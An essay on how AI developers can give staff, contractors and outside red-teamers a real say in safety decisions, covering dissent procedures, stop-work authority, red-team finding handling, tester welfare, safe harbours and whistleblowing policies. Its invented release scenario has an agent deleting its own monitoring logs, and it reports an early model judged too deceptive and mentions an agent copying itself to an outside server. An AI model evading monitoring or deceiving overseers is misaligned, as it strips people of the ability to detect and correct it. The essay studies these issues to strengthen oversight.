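Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the response to a dangerous capability. The framework listed three internal councils as examples. Before a general release, such a body had to judge the safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) adequate. The framework gave ordinary staff no part in the review. It also did not explain which council would prevail if they disagreed, so a researcher would have had trouble working out whom to persuade.

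*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies' frameworks it examined left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. It scored the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score for governance was 20%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 75%, so better rules already existed in the industry. The scores measure written commitments rather than behaviour, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

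### A seat for a worker

A developer could add a worker to the group that advises on releases. The worker would see the evidence before the decision was made and could ask why a test was missing. At OpenAI, however, the worker would have no binding vote, because the chair decides for the group.

Managers who appoint the workers' representative can choose someone with the right expertise, but a representative who has challenged them then depends on them for reappointment. An elected representative is more independent, but may be a popular colleague who can't judge a biology evaluation. An elected representative who has to keep the evidence secret also can't tell voters much about it.

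A company could reduce these problems by letting staff elect a representative from the people already cleared to see the results, for a fixed term that managers can't cut short. Contractors would need their own representative or a vote in the same election, since few of them would otherwise know any candidates. A representative is most useful for recurring decisions, such as which tests every model must pass. In a dispute over a single result, the representative may know less than the two or three people who ran the test.

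### Written dissent and the nuclear regulator's procedure

Workers who disagree with a decision could attach a written objection to the paper the chief executive uses to make it. This takes little effort and prevents "we disagree" from becoming "the team discussed some concerns" in a summary. Anthropic's staff comments are similar, but nobody is required to reply to them.

A written dissent can also do harm. Lawyers may discourage staff from writing things that a court could later read, which is a worry for a company that a state is already suing. People may soften what they write if they know the chief executive will see their names. If every release carries several dissents, executives will stop reading them.

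The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has handled formal dissent from its own staff for decades. It has one procedure for drafts, called non-concurrence, and another for positions the agency has already taken, called a differing professional opinion. The second is in the agency's Management Directive 10.159. Together they work roughly as follows:

1. The employee raises the disagreement with a supervisor, and many cases presumably end there.
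2. If the decision is still a draft, an employee whose sign-off it needs can refuse and write down why. Managers reply in writing, and the objection and the reply go up the approval chain with the draft.
3. If the agency has already taken its position, the employee can submit a differing professional opinion. A programme manager checks that it qualifies.
4. The head of the office or region concerned appoints a panel of three to review it, including one person whom the employee has put forward.
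5. The panel reports to the head of the office, who sends the employee a written decision. The agency aims to finish within 120 calendar days of accepting the case.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to its chair if the office reports directly to the commissioners.
7. When the case is closed, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file.

The 120 days are a target, and an appeal takes longer. In July 2013, Michael Peck, formerly the senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should not keep running until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand stronger earthquakes than the original design assumed. The agency rejected his final appeal in September 2014, about fourteen months later, and the plant ran in the meantime. The agency may have been right about the earthquakes, but a review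 that takes fourteen months can't affect a decision managers make next week.

The agency has roughly 3,000 employees, but only a handful of cases a year seem to reach a panel. That could mean that supervisors settle most disagreements early, or that staff expect reprisal for filing. In 2018 the agency's Office of Enforcement published a study of reprisal against staff who raised differing views, and some who had used the procedures reported that they had suffered for it. Staff can also object that the panel reports to the head of the office whose position they are disputing.

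Non-concurrence is the more useful model for an AI release because workers can object while the paper is still a draft. The panel suits slower questions, such as whether a company's standard test for cyberattack skills is still adequate. An AI developer would have to shorten every deadline, and it should let the objector choose one reviewer, as the nuclear regulator does.

### Stop-work authority

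Stop-work authority lets a worker halt an activity until someone has examined the danger. US offshore drilling rules, which regulators tightened after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, give it to everyone on the installation when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. A person the operator has named in advance, rather than the worker who stopped the job, decides when it restarts, after checking that the danger has passed.

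Separating the two decisions addresses much of the worry about mistaken workers, since a false alarm delays work only for as long as it takes to check. At an AI developer, the power suits training runs, risky tests and internal use of agents, where harm can happen within minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches already works this way, but only for its safety, security and research teams. A contractor watching an agent's logs at night might be the first to see it reach a forbidden website, and under a wider rule could stop it without first finding an employee.

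The objections are mostly about cost, because stopping a large training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. Engineers can usually restart from a saved copy of the model and lose hours of work rather than weeks, but frequent stops would still be expensive. An abrupt stop could also be dangerous if it switched off the monitoring along with the model. The company therefore has to decide beforehand what "stop" means for each system and practise it.

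Stop-work authority is harder to apply to a release, because the danger is seldom imminent in the way it can be on a drilling rig, and a worker could use the power to prolong an argument they had already lost. A short hold that expires unless a senior person renews it would be safer than an open-ended one. Stop-work authority also does not help when standards decline slowly and no single day's work looks dangerous.

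### An internal audit team that reports to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team within the company to check whether the company's risk management works. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board.

The proposal builds on the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line is the people who make the product, who are responsible for its risks. The second line helps and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, takes no part in running the business and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model would be in the first line and the Safety Advisory Group roughly in the second. The group can't also serve as the third line, since it helps make the decisions an auditor would examine.

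An internal auditor could compare the test logs with the report the chief executive received to see whether anyone had removed a dissent. Schuett also suggests that the internal audit team could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit.

Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture the audit team, and that the benefit depends on whether auditors can recognise a bad practice. The last problem may be serious at a frontier developer, where few people outside the research teams can tell whether a test was too easy. Studies of other companies link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they do not show that it would catch a flawed evaluation of an AI model.

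Anthropic's own review of how well it followed procedure in its first year under the policy found, among other faults, evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It now commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review also covers compliance with procedure and not whether the decisions were good. An internal team that reported to the board could look at both, though usually after the release. Audit therefore gives workers little influence over the decision in front of them, but it makes it riskier for managers to ignore the procedures that do give workers influence.

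### A release in ten working days

In this invented example, a developer plans to release a model at the end of the tenth working day. The model can answer questions and act as an agent on a customer's computer. On day six, the agent deletes part of its own activity log, which the company's monitoring relies on, in 4 of 50 test runs. The previous model did this in none of 50 runs.

Two researchers want to delay the release. The product manager thinks the result is a fluke, and it's unclear from the data whether that's right. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. If the two models were equally likely to delete logs, all four failures would still come from the new one about 6% of the time.

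The company could only consult the researchers, or it could set a rule for handling their written objections. Under that rule, the product manager would have to answer an objection within two working days, the objectors could then take it to the chief executive and a board member, and the release would wait until both steps were complete.

| Day | Consultation alone | Written answer and escalation |
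|---|---|---|
| 6 | The researchers raise the result at a team meeting | They attach a one-page objection to the release paper, stating what evidence would change their minds |
| 7 | The manager thanks them and calls it probable noise | The manager orders 200 more runs |
| 8 | The chief executive's summary mentions "a rare logging anomaly" | The agent deletes logs in 17 of the 200 runs. The manager answers that a second monitor would catch this |
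| 9 | The chief executive approves the release | The researchers escalate, because the second monitor reads the same logs |
| 10 | The company releases the whole model | The company releases the question-answering part and holds back the agent until the logs are out of its reach |

When the manager only had to consult the researchers, they gave their views and nobody lied, but the manager's belief that the result was noise went untested because no one had to defend it. Under the rule, the manager had to give a reason, so the researchers could see what was wrong with it, and the customers got most of the product on time.

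The same rule could have produced a different outcome. If the agent had deleted logs in only 1 of the 200 further runs, the manager's explanation would have seemed much more plausible and the full release could have gone ahead on day ten. Or the chief executive could have heard the researchers out, written down why the risk was acceptable and released everything. The researchers would have lost the dispute, but the board member would have known about it before the release.

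Managers could get around the rule by leaving the tests most likely to find problems until day nine. To prevent this, the rule would need another clause that postpones the release when a serious result arrives too late for the two steps. The company would also have to define "serious" in advance, so that disputes over a result don't turn into disputes over whether the rule applies.

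## Making red-team findings count

A written objection needs a finding to support it, but a finding goes through several people before anyone can cite it in a release paper, and any of them can unintentionally weaken or drop it. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that it is unclear how often companies fix the problems that red-teamers find.

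### From discovery to sign-off

Suppose a red-teamer plays an ordinary user who mentions a past eating disorder and asks a new chatbot for help losing weight. In 6 of 20 conversations, the model recommends dangerously little food. The steps for handling this finding apply to most others.

| Step | What should happen | How the finding can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The tester logs all 20 conversations, with the date and the model version | Testers get access so late that they note only the worst answer |
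| Severity rating | The safety team rates the finding high, because vulnerable people could get hurt | The product team resets it to medium because few users mention eating disorders |
| Owner | A named engineer has to deal with it by a set date | The report sits in a shared queue, or each team thinks it belongs to another |
| Fix | Engineers address the whole type of failure | Someone blocks the tester's exact wording |
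| Retest | The original tester repeats the conversations on the version due for release | Nobody retests, or the retest uses an older version |
| Acceptance of remaining risk | A senior person signs for what is left, gives a reason and sets a date to look again | The file says "mitigated" and gives no failure rate |
| Sign-off | Whoever approves the release sees a list of open findings | That person sees only an overall pass |

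The product team may have a fair point about severity, since a rating has to combine how bad the harm is with how often it will happen, and the team knows its users. But it also has a launch date to meet, and a tiny share of a large user base is still a lot of people. If a chatbot has 100 million weekly users and one in 10,000 of them brings up the subject, a 30% failure rate means about 3,000 dangerous answers a week. The product team could still propose a lower rating, as long as the original stays on file and someone outside the team decides.

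A quick retest proves little, because a model that still fails 30% of the time would pass five conversations in a row about one time in six. Twenty conversations without a failure would be good evidence that the fix had helped, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 conversations without a failure. Later training can also undo a fix, so it matters which version was tested.

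A summary can also soften a finding, as it did with the deleted logs in the ten-day example. To prevent that, the company could let the tester approve the sentence that describes the finding. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard report templates and argues that findings should be used in a developer's ongoing checks. In the chatbot example, engineers could turn the six failed conversations into a test that every later version must pass.

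### What developers disclose

Developers usually describe their red-teaming in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in 2023, and later a larger group for GPT-4o. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 experts came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online platforms. Readers also learn little from the number of testers about how long anyone tested. Some members of OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

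Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 disclosed that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem. This unusually frank account let readers follow the finding from discovery to fix, which they can seldom do when a card describes only the types of harm that testers looked for.

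*New AIWI Resource* summarises press reports from April 2025 in which anonymous insiders claimed that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions than the ones it released, and that under the old six-month schedule some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies, did not ask the companies to confirm any of the cases it collected. If the insiders are right about the two months, a few days of testing could miss similar dangers.

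A card would be more useful if it gave the number of serious findings, how many had been retested on the released version, and how many were still open. Developers could publish these figures without revealing how to attack the model.

### Four kinds of tester

| | Access | Independence | Pay | Confidentiality | Power to escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff red-teamers | Models in development, often with technical detail | Low, since the developer employs them | Salary, usually with shares | Employment contract and often a non-disclosure agreement | Can reach managers, but may be unable to refuse a task |
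| Contracted experts | Selected models for a limited time | Moderate; many have another job, but the developer picks them | Fees, or sometimes only credits and prestige | Usually a non-disclosure agreement | A contact at the developer |
| Workers supplied by other firms | Single tasks or answers | Low, since either company can end the work | Usually hourly | The supplier's rules and often the developer's too | The supplier's supervisor |
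| Independent researchers | Usually the released product | High, though the developer can close their accounts | Outside salary, grants or rewards for flaws | Terms of service and disclosure rules | Can publish, but only after the release |

Independent researchers can speak most freely, but they usually become involved after a developer has decided to release a model, when they can push for a fix or a withdrawal. Before a release, the developer relies on people who have promised it confidentiality, except for outside evaluators who have negotiated the right to publish.

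Staff also have blind spots. Silicon Valley engineers do not reflect the range of people who use their products, and Gillespie and colleagues recall that social media companies that relied on their own employees underestimated the abuse women and minorities faced. A larger and more varied group can help. At the DEFCON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, including people who could not program, tested leading models. But somebody still has to sort the results, and the companies don't have to act on them. Anthropic once had several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoke its model and judge whether the answers were harmful, which gave it a lot of data but little expert judgement.

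*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports accounts from academic testers that knowing people at OpenAI appeared to help outside researchers get into its access programmes, while others never received a reply. A company that picks its testers this way may miss the critics it most needs.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering leader at Microsoft, had no part in developing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. He tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Jones reported a vulnerability that he said let users get past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model the product ran on. He also found that the product could add harmful content to images when the request was harmless. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive,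 harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes a letter in which Jones wrote that when he asked for a car accident, the image sometimes included a sexually objectified woman.

On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers about the vulnerability, and they asked him to file it in Microsoft's internal security system as well. The team that handled the report replied the same day. It monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts, which the vulnerability did not affect, so it suggested he try OpenAI's website and closed the case. Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing. Five days later he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the post deleted immediately and would explain why. Jones deleted it, but told GeekWire that he never received an explanation.

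Jones also went to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to senior managers of the product. In January 2024, after explicit fake images of Taylor Swift had spread online, he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board.

Microsoft and OpenAI dispute the vulnerability Jones reported. Microsoft said it had investigated and that his techniques did not get past the filters in any of its image products, and OpenAI said much the same about its own systems. Microsoft also said that a senior product leader had passed his report to OpenAI, and that it had recommended he use its internal channels. Jones answered that he had used them. The denials were about bypassing the filters, so they did not settle whether harmless requests could produce harmful images.

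By 8 March, two days after Jones's last letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the requests that had produced such images. Users could still generate images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft said it constantly adjusts its filters, so the letters may not have been the only cause, but the timing suggests that they and the press coverage had some effect. The visible changes came fourteen weeks after the first report, which the security team had closed within a day. AIWI reports that Microsoft never took the product off the market.

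Microsoft had some reason to send Jones to the company that made the model. But Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the same problems, which suggests Microsoft could have fixed them without changing the model. His report might have stayed open if the company selling a product had to take responsibility for every finding about it, wherever the fault came from.

### What the work does to testers

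People who test a model for hateful or violent output have to spend much of the day producing it. They may need to think like a harasser or a trafficker, then read and grade the model's responses. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this "interactional labor". Unlike content moderators, who review material that other people have made, red-teamers help make the material they review. Some red-teamers describe nightmares, intrusive thoughts, symptoms of post-traumatic stress and moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame over acts that violate a person's own values.

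The argument that taking part is worse than watching relies heavily on evidence from other settings. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. They showed weaker signs when the character communicated only by text.

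Red-teaming a chatbot is very different from killing someone, and stress in a laboratory may soon pass, so we can't tell from either comparison how many red-teamers become ill. Anthropic measured the well-being of some of its red-teamers and found that they felt positive about the work, but *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) still described psychological research on red-teamers as limited. The risk probably also depends on the job, as *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) argues, since a salaried tester who attacks software does very different work from a rater who reads abuse.

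Pendse and colleagues look for protective habits in jobs that share part of red-teamers' work. Actors play people they would not want to be, therapists have to consider their own role in a patient's harm, conflict photographers document suffering, and moderators see the same kinds of material again and again. Companies can also offer warnings, breaks, a choice of topics and the right to opt out. These measures help little if a tester who opts out loses pay or falls behind a target. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may avoid a company's therapists because they fear for their jobs, so a therapist going unused does not mean that nobody needed one. Monitoring testers' moods can turn into surveillance.

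Secrecy adds to the strain. Content moderators rarely learn what their work achieved, and red-teamers often have to keep their discoveries confidential. If developers told red-teamers what happened to their findings, the work might be easier to bear, and red-teamers could object when a fix failed.

### The dismissed raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a company owned by Hitachi, employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to The Nation (2025). The raters edited, rewrote and tested answers for Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors at GlobalLogic and other staffing firms lost their jobs without warning, by their own account. HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025) reported their allegation that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions.

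GlobalLogic first paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, then brought in others through subcontractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Ricardo Levario, who led a team of super raters, circulated a union survey about pay and conditions before GlobalLogic dismissed him in February. He told Fortune (2025) that the company intimidates or fires workers who push for better conditions. He and others complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, though The Nation thought the Trump administration had left the board too weak to help them.

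According to The HR Digest, Google responds that it does not employ these workers, and that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for their employment and working conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union replies that Google should make sure its suppliers respect workers' rights. The claim of retaliation is unproven, and a company can have commercial reasons for cutting 200 jobs.

The dispute was about pay and conditions, not a safety finding. Even so, a rater who believes that a colleague lost his job over a pay survey has little reason to argue with a supervisor about a harmful answer. Raters and annotators do see serious faults. According to AIWI, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI told journalists anonymously in September 2025 that its chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. Whistleblower laws differ on whether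 they cover contractors.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Independent researchers risk losing their accounts rather than a job at the developer. Developers' terms generally forbid users to make a model produce harmful output, which a safety tester has to do. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. Researchers also told them that uncertainty about being suspended led people to study milder problems. This evidence comes from informal conversations with people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

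Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise testers a legal and a technical safe harbour. With the legal safe harbour, the company would not sue good-faith testers for breaking its terms, or under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. With the technical one, it would try not to penalise testers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. Testers would have to stay within the agreed systems, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

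Protection would depend on what a tester had done, and anyone who broke the rules would lose it, so criminals could not rely on simply claiming to be researchers. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, though a company might choose only friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith.

The promise would cover only civil claims. A company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and producing some kinds of images is a crime regardless of the reason. The proposal also concerns outsiders who test released systems, so it would not release a staff red-teamer or a contractor from a confidentiality agreement.

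Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft, although the exact scope remained unclear. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and kept the final say on whether researchers had acted in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by some of the researchers behind the proposal, still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

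HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, published standard terms for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts them promises not to take legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if someone else sues. The announcement named no AI developer that had adopted the terms. It mentioned Anthropic as a customer, but customers can choose whether to adopt them. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

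OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for reports of abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Its older security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, Infosecurity Magazine reported. A bounty gives testers somewhere to send a finding and perhaps some money, but it doesn't necessarily protect work outside its scope. OpenAI also has a separate bounty on biological risks, for which it chooses among applicants and requires those it selects to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

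Testers also need a way to report flaws that affect several companies. In software, a tester normally tells the company privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, cites evidence that disclosure by outsiders led software companies to fix flaws much faster. AI developers may need more time, since retraining a model can take more work than correcting a line of code.

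*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests centres that would send each report to every organisation subscribed to the relevant label. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama models, and a government agency might subscribe to anything about cybersecurity. Jones asked Congress for something similar, a public system that employees of AI companies could use without fear of retaliation. Such a system could have sent his report to Microsoft's product team and OpenAI on the same day, though neither would necessarily have had to reply.

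## Running an internal channel for safety concerns

Microsoft closed Shane Jones's first report within a day because it had reached a team that couldn't deal with it. An internal channel has to get a report to someone who can act on it and keep the identity of the worker who sent it private. These two aims often conflict because the details that let an investigator check a report also help colleagues guess who wrote it.

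### From the first report to the board

A company first has to decide who may report, what they may report and to whom. A single route is easy to remember, but a worker who distrusts the person receiving the reports has nowhere else to go. With several routes, a report about a flawed biology test may reach a personnel officer who doesn't understand it. A company can combine the two approaches by accepting reports through any route and requiring whoever receives one to log it in a single system. It also has to decide whether to include contractors, because a rater who can complain only to a staffing firm depends on that firm to pass bad news to its own customer.

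People who report a concern can give their names openly, reveal them only to the investigator, or stay anonymous. Named reports are the easiest to follow up. For anonymous ones, many companies pay an outside firm to run a platform that gives the reporter a password, so that the investigator can ask questions without learning who is answering. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries and concluded that programmes work better when people can report anonymously. Their advice is for a government office, and anonymity is harder to keep inside a company. If only two people knew that a manager had cancelled a test, the manager can suspect them even if the platform hides their names. The investigator can make guessing harder by checking every test from that month instead of asking only about the cancelled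 one.

Someone then has to sort the reports. A report that an agent is copying itself to an outside server needs a response within minutes, while one about test results filed late can wait. It is harder to tell whether a report describes a breach of the rules or a disagreement over a decision. Whoever sorts the reports can prevent an investigation by classifying a breach as a disagreement. A second person with technical knowledge could check that choice, and the person who filed the report could have a right to contest it.

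The investigator might be a compliance officer, a lawyer, the executive in charge of safety, an outside firm or a committee of the board. The safety executive understands the tests but may have approved the decision in question. An outside firm has no such stake but might need weeks to learn how the tests work. Company lawyers have a duty to the company. For that reason, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by legal departments. For a serious safety report, a company could pair an outside investigator with a technical employee from another team.

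Companies usually forbid retaliation, but the ban does little unless someone checks for breaches. A manager can wait months after a worker reports a concern, then cut the worker's bonus or leave them out of a project. With the worker's consent, someone outside the team could compare the worker's pay, ratings and assignments before and after the report. Nobody can do this for an anonymous report without first learning who made it.

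People who report a concern and hear nothing may assume the company has ignored them. AIWI collected six cases in which the whistleblower's name is public, and in all six the person tried internal channels before going outside the company. A company can acknowledge a report, give updates on set dates and explain the outcome. It may have to keep a colleague's punishment private, but it can normally tell the person who reported the concern whether a test was missing and whether anyone has since run it.

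A channel designed for reports of fraud or harassment usually leads to discipline. A safety report more often calls for a decision such as delaying a release, and that decision may be needed before the investigation ends. The investigator therefore needs the power to hold a release for a few days, or a quick way to reach someone who does.

The board can receive each serious report or only regular totals. Totals help directors notice trends, but a low total could mean that little went wrong or that people were afraid to report. A report about an executive needs a route to the board that the executive doesn't control.

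### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic announced in 2024 that staff could anonymously report problems with how it applied its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked the company to publish the reporting rules, or at least to let an outside auditor judge them. Anthropic published them in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the company the first frontier developer to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, though a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later.

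Anthropic's reporting rules cover only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover illegal conduct and all other concerns. Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members, though research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel. AIWI couldn't tell how far the rules covered contractors.

A worker therefore has to decide which channel fits a concern before reporting it. On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists an emergency system for incidents that may involve harmful use of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with California's law, covers cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not list them among the current thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A worker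 who learns that a cyberattack test never took place may therefore have found a breach that the anonymous channel doesn't cover.

Reports at Anthropic go through NAVEX, an outside reporting platform, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan. The officer knows what the policy requires and is senior enough to get a missing test done. But he and the chief executive also decide together on training and release, so he may have to investigate a decision he helped make. Reports about the officer's behaviour go instead to Anthropic's president, who was then Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It is less clear who would handle a report about a release the officer had approved if the report accused nobody.

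Anthropic also protects people who refuse to act against the Responsible Scaling Policy. A tester whose manager told her to mark an unfinished test as complete could say no without waiting for an investigation. Refusing would keep her name off a false record, but the manager could still ask somebody else to sign it.

Complaints about retaliation go to a manager or HR. This is the weakest part of the procedure for anonymous reporters, because to complain they would have to reveal that they had made a report. The manager may be the person retaliating, and an HR officer may not be able to tell whether a researcher was left out of an evaluation as punishment or for a sensible staffing reason.

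Anthropic promised to check compliance with the reporting rules through monitoring and both internal and external reviews. According to AIWI, no other frontier developer had promised this. The October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also required the officer to update the board regularly on serious breaches and overall trends. Anthropic has informally shared some information about the channel's use with METR, but AIWI was still waiting to see whether the company would publish such information regularly.

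Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer version of the reporting rules, and in July 2026 it still described the anonymous channel as one for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. But the policy, by then at version 3.4, no longer included the commitment to pause training, which Anthropic had withdrawn in February. A worker who thought Anthropic had broken that commitment could have reported a suspected breach in December 2025, but by July the same complaint might have counted only as a disagreement with management.

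### OpenAI's policies of 2024 and 2026

OpenAI (2024) published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its exit contracts. Staff and contractors could go to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service. OpenAI forbade its personnel from trying to identify anyone who used the line anonymously, and promised to protect people whose concerns turned out to be unfounded. It gave feedback case by case.

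The way OpenAI sorted concerns was a serious weakness. It would investigate alleged misconduct, including breaches of its safety policies, but it referred concerns about business and policy choices, such as launches, to the teams responsible for them. An engineer's concern that a launch was dangerous could therefore have gone to the people planning it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also pointed to a conflict of interest, since the channels ran through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute.

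OpenAI replaced this with a 13-page policy on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The Compliance team now manages the Integrity Line, and AI safety concerns have a separate category, which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm people. A worker doesn't have to claim that the company broke a rule, so the channel is open to many more safety reports than Anthropic's.

At OpenAI, Compliance reviews a safety concern with experts on the subject to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it can leave the decision with them. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The review could help a worker whose test result never reached the chief executive, but it offers much less to one who thinks the chief executive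 saw the result and made a bad decision.

OpenAI investigates misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case, and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after a retaliation or harassment case. AIWI counted these deadlines among the new policy's main improvements, but they apply only to misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to notify the reporter once the review is over but sets no deadline.

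The choice between the two procedures can depend on intent. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. A worker who notices a missing test usually can't know whether someone skipped it on purpose, and may need an investigation to find out.

The 2026 policy also drops the explicit ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. OpenAI now assures staff that it can't access the Integrity Line data that would identify them, but a manager could still guess who wrote a report from its content. Contractors must report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. Staff can go to a regulator at any time without telling the company. However, OpenAI (2026) stressed when it announced the policy that staff still may not reveal trade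 secrets except in disclosures that the law protects.

AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms of the 2024 policy, and judged that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had already been working on a revision. People who report concerns still have no stated right of appeal, and OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is of the legal team and the executives.

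| | Anthropic, December 2025 | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports covered | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Breaches of safety laws and policies; other objections go to the responsible team | Any good-faith safety concern |
| Who examines them | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's investigators | Compliance, with subject experts; investigators if it is misconduct |
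| Conflicts of interest | The president takes over if the officer is the subject | No stated rule | A check before assigning misconduct cases |
| Retaliation complaints | A manager or HR | Any of the channels, including the anonymous line | Any of the channels, including the anonymous line |

### A report that a required test was skipped

Suppose an AI developer has copied Anthropic's procedure, and its safety framework requires testing every major model before release to see whether it would help with biological weapons. Eight days before a planned launch, a tester finds that nobody has run this test on the final version, although the release paper lists it as complete.

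She asks her manager, who replies that the results for an earlier version are close enough. Many reports would stop at this point. She could also post in the company's general safety forum, where others might treat her concern as a suggestion for better testing next time. But she decides the issue is a breach and files an anonymous report that evening from her own laptop.

She leaves out the name of the results folder because only three people can open it. On day two the officer looks for the missing test in the wrong place and sends her a question through the platform. She doesn't dare log in at work, so she doesn't see the question until day four. The officer could have saved those two days by asking the testing team for all its results on the final version.

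By day five the officer knows that the test is missing and has to decide whether that is a breach. The manager argues that the final version is the same model with minor changes. The officer himself approved the release plan after reading the release paper, so agreeing with the tester would mean admitting that he missed something. Her report doesn't accuse him of anything, so it stays with him instead of going to the president. The company could avoid this conflict of interest by reassigning any report about a decision the officer approved.

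The officer finds a breach on day six. The test takes four days, but the launch is three days away. Filing a report doesn't delay the launch, so he has to persuade the chief executive to postpone it. The chief executive could accept the earlier results instead, but postpones the launch by two days, and the model passes.

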